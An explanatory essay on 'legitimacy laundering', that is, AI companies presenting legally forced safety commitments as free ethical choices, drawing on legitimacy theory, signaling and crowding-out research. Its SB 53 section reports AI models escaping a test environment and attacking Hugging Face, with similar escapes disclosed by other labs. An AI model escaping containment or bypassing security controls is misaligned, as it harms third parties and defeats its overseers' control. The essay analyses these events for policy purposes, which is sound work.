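# Legitimacy laundering: judging AI companies' ethics commitments made under legal pressure

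## What does "legitimacy laundering" mean?

Legitimacy laundering is the practice of presenting a change made under pressure as a free ethical choice to gain undeserved trust. Critics make this charge, under this name or others, when an AI company announces a safety or ethics commitment after a lawsuit, a regulator's threat or a scandal, then attributes it to its own values. In May 2025, for example, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped a plan to end its nonprofit parent's control of the business. OpenAI mentioned the talks in its announcement but presented the outcome as its own decision, in service of its mission.

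The accusation has three parts, and a critic needs all of them:

- The change would not have happened without the pressure.
- The company presents the change as an expression of its own values.
- The audience (customers, staff, legislators, journalists) gives the company more trust than the change earns.

Nobody can observe what a company would have done without legal pressure, so critics have to infer it from the company's earlier plans, what its lawyers argued before they gave way, and the dates. It is easy to argue that pressure caused a commitment when a company fought a rule for two years and adopted it the week it settled. It is harder when the company already had a half-finished policy and published it early, because the pressure may have changed only the date.

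The claim about presentation is the easiest to check, because the company's announcements are public. A company meets this part of the definition if it denies the pressure, leaves it out, or mentions it only in passing as a helpful conversation.

The claim about trust is the hardest to establish. Audiences sometimes don't believe the company's story, in which case the company has tried to launder its legitimacy and failed. The claim also assumes some view of how much trust a forced change earns. That is surely more than none, because a company that tests its products under a court order is still testing them.

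### Where the phrase comes from

"Legitimacy laundering" has no settled scholarly definition and is not credited to any single author. It builds on older terms that are easier to trace. "Reputation laundering" appeared in a 1996 book on the United Nations and organised crime, where it meant acquiring respectability in a new environment. The Guardian used it in the headline of a 2010 report on London public relations firms that worked for heads of state with poor human rights records. "Policy laundering" means disguising where a piece of legislation came from.

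All these phrases borrow from money laundering. Laundered money is real money whose origin has been hidden. Similarly, a laundered commitment may be real, and the company may have changed its conduct exactly as it promised. The deception, if there is one, is in the company's explanation of why it did so.

The "-washing" words come instead from "whitewash", a paint used to cover dirty walls. Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in 1986 to criticise companies that falsely promoted an environmentally friendly image, and "ethics washing" follows the same pattern. Both terms imply that the conduct behind the image is still bad.

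### Legitimacy

Most sociological research on legitimacy starts from the definition in Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995): a generalised perception that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" within some socially constructed system of norms and beliefs. This perception lets an organisation operate without constant challenge, but it can differ from how the organisation actually behaves. Because it is generalised, credit for one good act can also spread to parts of the organisation that had nothing to do with it.

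Suchman distinguished three forms of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its approval, and cognitive legitimacy on the organisation being so familiar that people take it for granted. A company that merely obeys a court can keep its pragmatic legitimacy because its customers still want the product, but it gains little moral legitimacy because people seldom admire obedience to a court order. Legitimacy laundering is mainly an attempt to gain moral legitimacy from that obedience.

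A later refinement by Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Legitimacy*, helps show what a company under attack has lost. They sort organisations into four states: "accepted", "proper", "debated" and "illegitimate". Nobody has examined an accepted organisation lately, a proper one has been examined and passed, and people actively disagree about a debated one. Their example is a long-standing food company that shoppers take for granted but government inspectors check regularly. Its position is less secure with the inspectors than with shoppers, even when it passes, because the inspectors will check it again.

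Scandals can push an organisation down this scale. Deephouse and colleagues note that scandals have destroyed a few organisations, such as Enron and its auditor Arthur Andersen, while most, such as BP and Exxon, carry on under lingering doubts. In these terms, a lawsuit over safety moves an AI company from "accepted" to "debated", and the company must be examined to return honestly. Critics who allege laundering object that the company regains acceptance on the strength of its own account, without anyone having examined it.

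### Decoupling and ethics washing

A commitment can also be hollow regardless of who prompted it. Through decoupling, an organization formally adopts a policy without changing its daily practice. The idea comes from a 1977 article by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, which Deephouse and colleagues count among the founding texts of their field.

Meyer and Rowan argue, roughly, that society expects an organisation to have certain structures, such as a safety department or a written rule, and that an organisation without them looks negligent. A no-smoking sign protects its owner from that charge whether or not anyone enforces it. But the expected structures often interfere with the work or conflict with each other, so managers who checked closely whether practice matched the rules would produce a public record of failure. Instead, they inspect little, state their goals vaguely and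 leave the real decisions to professionals, while outsiders go on assuming that the rules work.

No one has to lie in this account. An AI company could decouple in the same way by announcing that a safety team reviews every new model, then setting release dates that the team has no power to change.

Ethics washing means using ethical language or ethics bodies to look responsible without changing conduct. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, assumes that most people already know the term. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes ethics turning into "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". Ethics then appears in principles documents and values pages, while product plans, release cycles and partnerships determine what the company does. Companies also prefer words like "safety", "trust" and "responsibility" to the more political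 language of justice.

Writers disagree about whether ethics washing requires a bad intention, such as a wish to prevent regulation, or only a gap between words and deeds. The gap is the better test for outsiders, who can observe conduct but only guess at motives.

Google's 2019 ethics council is the standard example. On 26 March 2019, Kent Walker (2019) announced in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that an outside panel would help Google apply the AI principles it had published the previous June. According to Piper (2019), in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council was to have eight members and meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as military work and algorithms that treat groups of people unequally. The members were unpaid volunteers, and Google's engineers were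 free to ignore their advice.

Time reported that within a week one person had declined the invitation, while staff had petitioned against another, whom outside advocates also criticised. On 4 April, nine days after the launch, Google ended the council. Walker's announcement now carries a note that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that Google was "going back to the drawing board".

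Critics saw the affair as a clear case of ethics washing. The council's lack of power supports them, though it closed before anyone could learn whether engineers would have listened to it. It is a poor example of legitimacy laundering, however, because no court or regulator had made Google create the council, and Google claimed no moral credit for closing it. The company more or less admitted that protest had forced the closure.

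Accusations of ethics washing and legitimacy laundering need different evidence. To show ethics washing, a critic has to find a gap between what a company professes and what it does. A critic alleging laundering has to establish why the company changed, and can succeed even if the company has fully kept its word. An announcement may deserve both labels if the company adopted the policy under threat, boasts about it and doesn't put it into practice.

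### Degrees of compulsion

A promise made after and because of outside pressure is a compelled commitment, but "compelled" covers very different situations:

- Under a court order, a judge has ruled against the company and told it what to do, and disobedience risks punishment for contempt.
- In a settlement, the company accepts binding terms to end a case. If the terms bind it to a regulator or court for a set period, with penalties for breach, the settlement is a consent order.
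- A condition negotiated with a regulator is the price of something the company wants, such as permission for a merger or a new corporate structure.
- When legislators threaten a law or prosecutors a case, nothing binds the company yet, and it promises something in the hope that the threat will go away.
- In a scandal without legal threat, the pressure comes from staff, customers and the press, and the company can try to wait them out.

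The list runs roughly from more to less binding, but a company can be under strong pressure to make a promise and little pressure to keep it. A credible threat of prosecution may frighten a board far more than a modest settlement would. Yet a promise made to avoid prosecution may bind nobody once the prosecutor loses interest, while the settlement remains binding.

These situations also differ in how much of the promise the company wrote. A judge may dictate every term. In a settlement, the two sides negotiate, and the company will try to make the concessions that burden it least. After a scandal, the company writes the whole promise itself. It was then forced only in a limited sense, because it had to do something but could choose what to do.

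Laundering is easiest when outsiders must rely mainly on the company's own account of its reasons. A court order is normally public, so it is easy to contradict a company that claims to have acted freely. But a regulator's condition may come out of private meetings, and outsiders then depend on what the participants choose to tell them.

Real cases often move from one situation to another, as when a scandal leads to an investigation that ends in a settlement. Critics do best to establish when a company made its promise and what pressure it faced at the time. If it published a policy two months before the first subpoena, for example, the timing is weak evidence that prosecutors forced the policy.

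### What laundering is not

Suppose a company releases a chatbot without testing how it responds to children. Parents sue, a state attorney general joins them, and the company settles and agrees to do that testing. It could then describe what happened in several ways.

The company might say only that it has agreed to run the tests and will run them. Even if the company is grudging, this is not legitimacy laundering, because it is complying without claiming any virtue.

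A company might say that the attorney general had spotted a problem its own staff missed. Crediting the regulator openly may well earn the company trust, but that trust would be based on true information.

Or its managers might read the court papers, be appalled, and come to believe that they should have tested all along. Some people inside the company may even have argued for the tests for years and lost, until the lawsuit strengthened their position. They are all sincere when they call testing "our values", even though the lawsuit prompted the change.

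It would be laundering for the company to announce that protecting children has always been at the heart of everything it does, because "always" leaves out the lawsuit. Managers who have really changed their minds can give a true account of how that happened, including the lawsuit.

Companies that settle lawsuits commonly admit no wrongdoing, and their lawyers may advise against any sentence that sounds like an admission. A company might therefore avoid mentioning the lawsuit out of caution rather than to gain moral credit, so silence about the pressure is much weaker evidence of laundering than a claim to have acted freely.

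### An accusation to test case by case

None of this means that a reform that follows a lawsuit should be presumed to be laundering. A critic who applies the word to every such reform leaves companies no respectable way to obey the law, and can dismiss the reforms without reading them. Harcourt similarly thinks that criticism of AI in general can become a way for people to obscure their own responsibility for the values these systems embody. A critic who takes every announcement at its word makes the opposite mistake, giving companies credit without checking whether they have earned it.

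Meta, which owns Facebook, set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about users' posts. The board was an experiment in self-regulation, in which a company or industry writes and enforces its own rules, and it had many sceptics. Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, found that it had in some ways defied them by becoming meaningfully independent of Meta, revealing processes that outsiders could not see before, and bringing about real reforms in how the company moderates content. Douek still called its promise of legitimacy empty. Anyone who judged the board on the day Meta announced it would have missed one side of this assessment.

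## What does a company gain by presenting a forced change as its own choice?

When a regulator forces a company to change, claiming the change as its own choice has few drawbacks compared with complying quietly. Doing so may reduce public demand for laws, partly protect the company from other companies' scandals, lead to lighter punishment, and give it a part in writing the next set of rules.

### Less demand for law

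People who want a new law have to organise, raise money and hold legislators' attention, so they will only try if the law would improve things enough to justify the effort. A company can prevent the law by making improvements itself until the remaining gain is too small to fight for. Economists call this pre-emption, and *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents a formal model of it.

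In the model, a company first decides how far to restrain itself. Consumers see its choice and decide whether political action is worth the effort and expense. If they act, a political contest determines the rule. Otherwise, the company's own level of restraint stands.

A made-up example shows why this works. Suppose a law would make a factory cut its pollution by ten units, each worth $10 to the people living nearby, and campaigning for the law would cost them $40. If the factory does nothing, the neighbours campaign, because they can gain $100 for $40. If the factory voluntarily cuts six units, the law would add only four more, worth $40, so the campaign is no longer worth running. The factory avoids cutting those four units. The neighbours are no worse off, because they get $60 worth of cleaner air without campaigning, and a successful campaign would have left them with the same $60 after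 costs.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that companies released less in response. Membership is a rough measure, since a place with many conservationists probably also has many customers and employees who dislike pollution. Companies might also clean up to save money. Lyon mentions in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that pollution may be a symptom of wasteful production.

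The outcome is good for the neighbours only if they can see how much the factory has cut. If they can't, it might cut two units and give the impression that it had cut six. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, a study of how company initiatives affect support for law, sets the same condition, that self-regulation can spare everyone a political fight only if the initiative is genuine.

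*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) provides the best evidence on how closely people look at voluntary programmes. It reports experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, three groups that often press for environmental rules. The researchers asked participants how far they supported a strict measure, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary programme and asked again. The programme varied in depth (companies would use 70% recycled plastic, or only 30%) and in breadth (every company in the industry would join, or only half).

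Modest voluntary programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups. In a plain-language summary, Malhotra (2019) also reported simulations of the political contest that would follow. Supporters of regulation won 68% of the time when there was no voluntary programme, 16% when the programme was broad but shallow, and 4% when it was broad and deep. When only half the industry joined, the figure fell only slightly from 68%. Malhotra concluded that greenwashing may work if a whole industry does it together.

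These are survey answers given minutes after reading a short description, and the percentages come from simulated contests, not real votes. The experiments also compared a voluntary programme with no programme. They didn't compare it with an identical programme imposed by a court, which is the comparison that matters most for laundering. Malhotra's explanation suggests that the imposed programme would do less to make heavier rules look unnecessary. Companies use voluntary steps to signal that they are solving the problem on their own, whereas a company acting under a court order sends no such signal and, if anything, has shown that the courts were needed.

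On these numbers, one AI developer volunteering a reform would do little to weaken support for a law, but a shallow pledge signed by every developer might weaken it a great deal. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* argues that shallow measures adopted by a whole industry are the most efficient for companies, but that citizens may turn on them if someone publicly denounces how little the measures do.

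Governments have sometimes accepted self-regulation in place of law. *Governmental Regulation and Self-Regulation* (Volden and Wiseman, 2012) describes how this happened with online privacy in the US. In the late 1990s, many internet companies said that they protected personal data to a high standard, and almost nobody could check. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, told Congress in 1998 and 1999 that self-regulation might be enough. In May 2000 it asked for legislation instead, but the Clinton administration rejected the request. Volden and Wiseman thought that this had turned out fairly well, because tens of millions of Americans felt safe enough to shop online. That is a lenient test of privacy, and they were writing six years before the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's harvesting of Facebook users' data.

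They judged self-regulation in finance much more harshly. In 2001, US banking regulators let private credit-rating agencies' grades influence how much capital banks had to hold against bundles of loans. The agencies were under pressure to give good grades, and banks could shop around for the best ones. Many of those bundles collapsed in value before the 2008 crisis, and the banks lacked the capital to cover their debts.

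*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2013) models a company that activists can boycott. In the model, the company benefits from being able to regulate itself only if a regulator might otherwise step in. It then regulates itself to keep the regulator away. Without a regulator, the possibility of self-regulation hurts the company because it gives the activists something to hold out for.

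### Shelter from other companies' scandals

One company's accident can cost its competitors money, because outsiders find it hard to tell a careful company from a careless one. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) compare an industry's reputation to a shared fishery, which one user can spoil for the rest.

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The US chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes that it began issuing in late 1989. The first code required companies to tell local people about the risks of their plants, and members gave thousands of plant tours. From 1990, the association required all members to take part.

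Barnett and King identified 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 that had injured or killed someone, leaving out Bhopal as too extreme. They then measured how far the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations departed from their expected paths in the five days after an accident at another company.

Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share price. The loss was about 1.1% between Bhopal and Responsible Care, and negligible afterwards. Barnett and King tested whether investors had just forgotten Bhopal by adding the time since the disaster to their model, but it explained almost nothing further. Only about 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal, so the rise after it is less certain than the fall after Responsible Care.

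The benefit was that accidents at member companies did less damage to the rest of the industry than they had before the programme existed. But members were no better protected than non-members when another company had the accident. Barnett and King suspect that openness explains the reduced damage, because an accident is less of a surprise if the company has already told people about its risks. The association also helped members respond quickly. They quote a city manager who had lost some earlier fears of an Exxon plant after touring it.

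None of this required the plants to become cleaner, and earlier studies had found that members cut their pollution no faster than non-members. The association spent millions on advertising, but no outside body certified that members followed the codes. A critic would call this legitimacy laundering, because the industry regained trust without independent examination.

Responsible Care is in one respect an awkward example for the critics, because industry leaders were open about what had prompted it. Robert Kennedy, Union Carbide's chief executive at the time, later credited Bhopal "more than anything else", and a Dow Chemical vice president called it "the wake-up call". An industry can apparently admit that a disaster forced it to change and still benefit from its response. Perhaps the public cared more about being let into the plants than about the reason.

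### Lighter punishment

Since 1991, US judges sentencing a company for a federal crime have used guidelines to score its blameworthiness. Every company starts with five points. Judges add points if, for example, senior managers took part or the company obstructed the investigation. They subtract three if, at the time of the offence, the company had an effective compliance programme, meaning a working system for preventing and detecting crime.

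The score sets the range of the fine. A company with five points and a base fine of $10 million faces a fine of $10 million to $20 million. With three points fewer, the range falls to $4 million to $8 million. The guidelines have been advisory since 2005, but judges still have to consult them.

The language of values has a legal use. Since 2004, the definition of an effective programme has included promoting a culture that encourages ethical conduct, so a company that wants the discount has a reason to describe its controls as part of its character. A lawyer would advise it to do so even if no one at the company had considered ethics.

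The US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, reported in 2022 that judges had granted the discount to only 11 of the nearly 5,000 organisations sentenced over three decades. That count probably understates the value of a compliance programme, since a company with a convincing one may never reach sentencing. Federal prosecutors consider these programmes when deciding whether to bring charges, and they look at the programme both at the time of the offence and at the time of their decision. A company that reforms during an investigation can therefore still hope to impress the prosecutor, though it is too late to earn the three-point discount from a judge.

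These guidelines are the clearest case of a rule that rewards companies for appearing to police themselves. But they cover crimes, and the lawsuits against AI companies have mostly been civil, so any effect on AI settlements is indirect, through lawyers who have learned to present reform as self-policing.

### A part in writing the rules

Legislators drafting a technical law need advice from people who understand the technology. They will probably listen more readily to a company that seems to want the law than to one that opposes it, and a company they listen to can ask for rules it already follows.

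Yandle (2008), in *Rethinking Protection of Competition and Competitors*, argues that industries support many regulations to raise their competitors' costs or drive them out, often with the backing of consumer groups. He calls such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", because Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales out of conviction, while bootleggers supported them to sell more illegal drink. A company that presents a profitable rule as a matter of principle is trying to combine the bootleggers' profit with the Baptists' moral standing.

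OpenAI's conduct over SB 53, a California law, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company is acting by choice or under legal pressure. The law requires large AI developers to report serious incidents and to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do about them. OpenAI lobbied against it in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had already vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. According to Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions before it became law, after lobbying by the technology industry.

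In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 21 August, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California in a LinkedIn post to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law.

The company asked for the law to require developers to monitor frontier models (the most capable ones) for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation. The post defined such incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. The company also wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

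OpenAI made these requests as part of a wider plan. IT之家's *OpenAI一改此前立场，呼吁加州强化AI安全法案* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, says the company supports "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible safety rules that later become the basis of a national standard. California's rules would then matter well beyond the state.

#### Seeking an advantage

OpenAI has already paid for much of what it wants the law to demand. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports the company's claim that its tighter security had taken "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If the law imposed the same expense on everyone, OpenAI would no longer be at a disadvantage. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, pointed out that large companies can absorb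 such costs and competitors may not be able to.

The definition of a serious incident also suits OpenAI because it roughly describes what had just happened at Hugging Face, and OpenAI was now spending heavily to prevent a repeat. In these accounts, OpenAI did not ask California to restore the liability that legislators had removed in 2025. A critic could therefore argue that OpenAI offered the state a modest amendment to pre-empt a harsher one.

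SB 53's duty to publish a framework applies only to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more. If the new duties kept that threshold, they would mostly burden other large developers, which can also afford them. That is a problem for the idea that OpenAI wants to crush small rivals, though a company about to cross the threshold would have more to fear.

#### Learning from the incident

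The attack exposed a gap in the law. Constantin reports that it fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, and that OpenAI revealed it anyway. OpenAI deserves a little less credit for this than it seems to, because Hugging Face, the victim, might have made the attack public in any case. OpenAI had not released the models that carried out the attack, so an amendment that covers models before release is a sensible response.

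Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had no reason to do OpenAI a favour, yet *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that he too thinks settling for the narrower law was a mistake.

OpenAI also paused some internal work on a model called Astra until it could put stronger security controls in place, and began to rewrite its safety rules. In the post, OpenAI gave recent incidents as a reason for better safeguards, so it did not hide what had prompted the post. But it said it aimed to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry", which makes a problem that had just surfaced at OpenAI sound like everybody's. That is partly true, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

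#### Telling the two apart

Readers can't tell from the post whether the company has learned its lesson or is seeking an advantage, because either kind of company could have written it. The two kinds should behave differently once legislators start to change the proposal.

The most useful evidence would be OpenAI's response to an amendment that burdened it more than its rivals. Legislators might restore liability for harm, or send outside inspectors into the largest laboratories. A company that had learned from the attack might dislike some of the details, but it should accept in principle that its own models need closer checking. One that wanted an advantage would publicly support monitoring while privately trying to remove the other requirements. Letters to legislative committees would help distinguish the two, because the committees' published analyses list a bill's supporters and opponents.

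If OpenAI asked to lower the threshold so that the monitoring duty covered much smaller developers, its reasons would need examining. There is an honest case for this, since a small company's model can also break into other people's computers. The request would be more credible if OpenAI also proposed cheaper ways for small companies to comply or offered them its monitoring tools.

Knowing when the idea arose would also help. Internal documents showing that OpenAI's safety staff had wanted such monitoring before July would support the view that the attack gave them more influence. Policy team documents discussing the effect on competitors would count against it. Outsiders rarely see either kind unless a court case makes them public.

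Finally, if the amendment failed, OpenAI would be free to stop monitoring its models during training, which would save it money. If it kept monitoring while its rivals did not, it would be hard to argue that OpenAI had only wanted to raise their costs.

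## What does a commitment made under pressure reveal about the company?

OpenAI's post about SB 53 left outsiders unsure what kind of company had written it. Economists have worked on similar problems since the 1970s, mostly in cases involving job applicants and expert advisers. Their basic answer is that outsiders learn something from an act only if one kind of actor is more likely to do it than another. Legal pressure undermines this evidence because it pushes every kind of company towards the same act.

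### Costly signals and cheap talk

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers could recognise productive workers when they could see only the workers' education. In his main example, a less productive worker is worth 1 to an employer and a more productive worker is worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker half as much. Spence's later chapter *Signaling, Screening, and Information* includes effort and unpleasantness in this cost as well as money.

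Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. That education costs a less productive worker 1.5 and a more productive worker 0.75. Since it raises pay by 1, only the more productive workers get it. The employers' belief that educated workers are more productive is then correct, even if the schooling taught nobody anything useful.

This works only because education is harder for one group than for the other. If a law forced everyone to take 1.5 units, employers could no longer use a diploma to tell the groups apart. A legal threat has much the same effect on a safety commitment, because companies that care about safety and companies that don't both want to avoid the penalty for refusing.

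Some commitments made under pressure still distinguish careful companies from careless ones. For example, letting an outside assessor publish whatever it finds is a small risk for a company that tests its models carefully but a large one for a company that skimps on testing.

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it has no direct consequences for the speaker and nobody can check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a well-informed sender advising a receiver who wants somewhat different things. They found that the sender reports only the range in which the facts lie.

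In a hypothetical example, a regulator wants restrictions on an AI model to match its danger, rated from 0 to 10. The regulator thinks every level is equally likely. The company knows the true level and wants restrictions one point looser than the danger warrants. If the regulator believed exact figures, a company whose model was at 6 would report 5. The regulator would learn to add a point, the company would then subtract another, and exact figures would soon be useless to the regulator.

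The company can still report honestly if it says only whether the danger is above or below 7. The regulator then sets restrictions at the middle of the reported range, which is 3.5 for a low report and 8.5 for a high one. A company at exactly 7 wants restrictions of 6, which is 2.5 away from both. Any company below 7 therefore prefers 3.5 and any company above 7 prefers 8.5, so neither gains by lying. But if the company wanted restrictions at least 2.5 points looser than the regulator does, the regulator would learn nothing even from this vaguer report.

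According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024), a sender whose interests match the receiver's exactly can reveal everything, while one whose interests are directly opposed can convey nothing useful. Most corporate announcements are not quite cheap talk, because a false statement can lead to a lawsuit or a hostile news story. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places communication on a continuum from lying without penalty to making claims the listener can verify. A claim about motive is close to the first end, because it is hard to prove that a company did not care.

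In a settlement, a company often promises to spend money, for example on tests, and attributes the promise to its values. Including that explanation adds no expense, and a company indifferent to those values would write the same one.

### How far the evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. In its odds form:

*odds that the company cares, after the evidence = odds before × (share of caring companies that would do this ÷ share of indifferent companies that would)*

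Here, a caring company is one whose managers would want the reform even if nobody were pressing them. The numbers that follow are invented to show how the rule works.

Suppose 30% of AI companies care. The odds that any one of them does are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. One company then freely promises to run certain safety tests, a promise that 60% of caring companies and 20% of indifferent ones would make. Caring companies are three times as likely to make it, so the odds that this company cares rise to 3 times 0.43, or about 1.29, which is a probability of 56%.

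If a prosecutor threatens to sue any company that refuses to make an ethics commitment, 95% of companies that care about ethics and 90% of indifferent ones might make it. The ratio of those two rates is about 1.06, so the commitment barely changes the probability that a company cares.

| What outsiders see | Caring companies that do this | Indifferent companies that do this | Ratio | Chance that the company cares |
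|---|---|---|---|---|
| A free commitment | 60% | 20% | 3.0 | rises from 30% to 56% |
| The same commitment under threat | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | rises from 30% to 31% |
| The company keeps the forced commitment after the threat ends | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | rises from 31% to 55% |
| The company drops it after the threat ends | 20% | 70% | 0.29 | falls from 31% to 11% |
| The company goes well beyond the demand during the threat | 40% | 10% | 4.0 | rises from 31% to 64% |

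If a company keeps a forced commitment once it is free to stop, outsiders should end up judging it almost the same as one that volunteered. So the commitment's origin need not count against the company forever. But that evidence comes only after the pressure ends, so outsiders who give full credit on the day of the announcement give it too early.

How much a commitment reveals depends heavily on the strength of the threat. If the threat were so weak that only half of the indifferent companies gave in, a commitment would raise the estimate to about 45%. So it helps to know whether a company faced a likely prosecution or a few critical articles.

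Keeping a promise is also weaker evidence when the promise is easy to keep. A company that has already hired testers and built the software may carry on out of habit, or because it expects the prosecutor to return. If 60% of indifferent companies would carry on for these reasons, the estimate reaches only about 38%. Keeping the promise reveals more when the tests are delaying a profitable release.

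The same caution applies to companies that do more than a demand requires. A company told to test its chatbot with teenagers might also add an ethics page and hold a conference on child safety. A company indifferent to child safety would readily do both, so these extras are almost no evidence of concern. Publishing the tests the chatbot failed would be stronger evidence.

### How pressure can change motives

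Pressure may change how much people at the company care about what it has promised, or how they act on that concern. So far we have assumed that the company either cares or doesn't, and that pressure only hides which.

Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, modelled a person deciding how much good to do. The person chooses an amount *a* that makes this total as large as possible:

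*(v<sub>a</sub> + v<sub>y</sub>·y)·a − C(a) + μ<sub>a</sub>·E(v<sub>a</sub> | a, y) − μ<sub>y</sub>·E(v<sub>y</sub> | a, y)*

Here *v<sub>a</sub>* is how much the person cares about the cause, *v<sub>y</sub>* is how much they care about money, *y* is the reward for each unit of good done, and *C(a)* is what doing it costs them. The last two terms are reputation, meaning how generous and how greedy observers judge the person to be after seeing both the deed and the reward. The two *μ*s are the weights the person puts on those judgements. A fine for failing to act works the same way as a reward for acting.

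A bigger reward makes a good deed more attractive, but it also makes observers doubt the person's motives, so the deed earns less admiration. Sometimes the lost admiration outweighs the reward, and people do less good than they would have without it. Economists call this crowding out. Bénabou and Tirole cite experiments in which workers made less effort under contracts that specified fines for poor work. They also warn against treating the effect as universal, since there is plenty of evidence that ordinary incentives work, especially in workplaces.

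The formula also shows what a company gains by hiding a threat. Its reputational terms depend on what observers know about *y*. If they don't know about the threat, they judge the company as if it had acted without pressure, so it avoids punishment and is also admired.

The best-known evidence of crowding out comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) followed ten centres for 20 weeks in 1998. All closed at four o'clock, and their contracts did not specify what would happen if parents were late. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began charging parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) for being ten or more minutes late. Twelve weeks later, they dropped the fine without explanation.

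Before the fine, the six centres averaged 8.0 late pick-ups a week each. They averaged 16.4 during the fine and 18.7 in the four weeks after it ended. Over the same three periods, the four centres that never had a fine averaged 10.0, 9.2 and 8.3.

Gneezy and Rustichini gave two explanations and could not choose between them. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on a teacher's kindness until the fine made her time something they could buy. Or they may have held back because they vaguely feared the centre would eventually do something drastic, then learned from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. The second explanation applies more easily to companies because it doesn't depend on guilt. A company that fears an unknown penalty may be more careful than one whose settlement lists the penalties.

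In October 2005, an Econlib post quoted the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein complaining that nobody had checked the research assistants' records from the study and that he could not get permission to talk to the teachers. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) describes a repeat of the experiment at ten centres over 18 weeks, where the managers had agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness rose again under the fine, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. The parents who were late most often at the start increased their lateness most.

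In later online surveys, by contrast, people who read about a similar day-care said they would be late less often if it introduced a fine, and would go back to their old habits when the fine ended. Answers about an imaginary case are weaker evidence than records of real parents, but the disagreement is a good reason not to treat the Haifa result as a general rule. Gneezy and Rustichini also thought that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

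It is unclear whether this applies to companies. A company has lawyers to work out what a breach would cost, and it probably treated fines as prices already. But its employees' motives can change, as the parents' may have. If engineers used to run a test because they thought it was right, and now run it because a legal commitment requires it, they may stop when the commitment expires. Short and Toffel found that US companies kept promises to police themselves more often when they made them without an explicit threat of sanctions.

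### Can an insincere promise bind?

A serious counterargument is that even an insincere commitment restrains the company that makes it. A company that falsely describes a forced reform as its deepest value gives its critics a standard to judge it by, and may find it awkward to fall below that standard later.

In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, Elster (1995) describes how politicians writing constitutions defend self-interested demands by appealing to the public good. Large parties say the country needs stable government when they argue for voting systems that favour them, and small parties argue for proportional representation in the name of democracy. Having to argue this way still constrains them, an effect Elster calls "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". They can't make demands that they couldn't defend in terms of the public good, and once they have appealed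 to a principle, they can't easily reject it when an opponent appeals to it.

Elster gives two cases in which public statements did bind people. The delegates who wrote the US constitution in 1787 met in secret, partly because, as James Madison later explained, members who had committed themselves in public would have felt obliged to stay consistent. In the French assembly of 1789, every speaker argued in terms of the public interest. Radicals insisted on voting by roll call so that spectators could circulate opponents' names in Paris, and many delegates voted against their own convictions.

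Elster also saw drawbacks to debating in public. It encourages stubbornness and grandstanding, and in the French case fear made the delegates conform. Insincere appeals to the public interest are "parasitic on genuine appeals", he writes, because they work only while some of the audience really cares about the public interest.

In 2013, the communication scholars Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen made a similar case about companies, using the term "aspirational talk" for when a company describes itself as more responsible than it yet is. They argue that the gap between description and practice can push the company to improve, so it is not necessarily a fault. If critics punish every such gap, companies may promise less or keep quiet about their goals.

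Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, looked for this process in banking by studying the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard under which banks check the large projects they finance for social and environmental harm. The study drew on 42 interviews with bankers, campaigners and other experts, and on more than 750 documents from 2003 to 2010.

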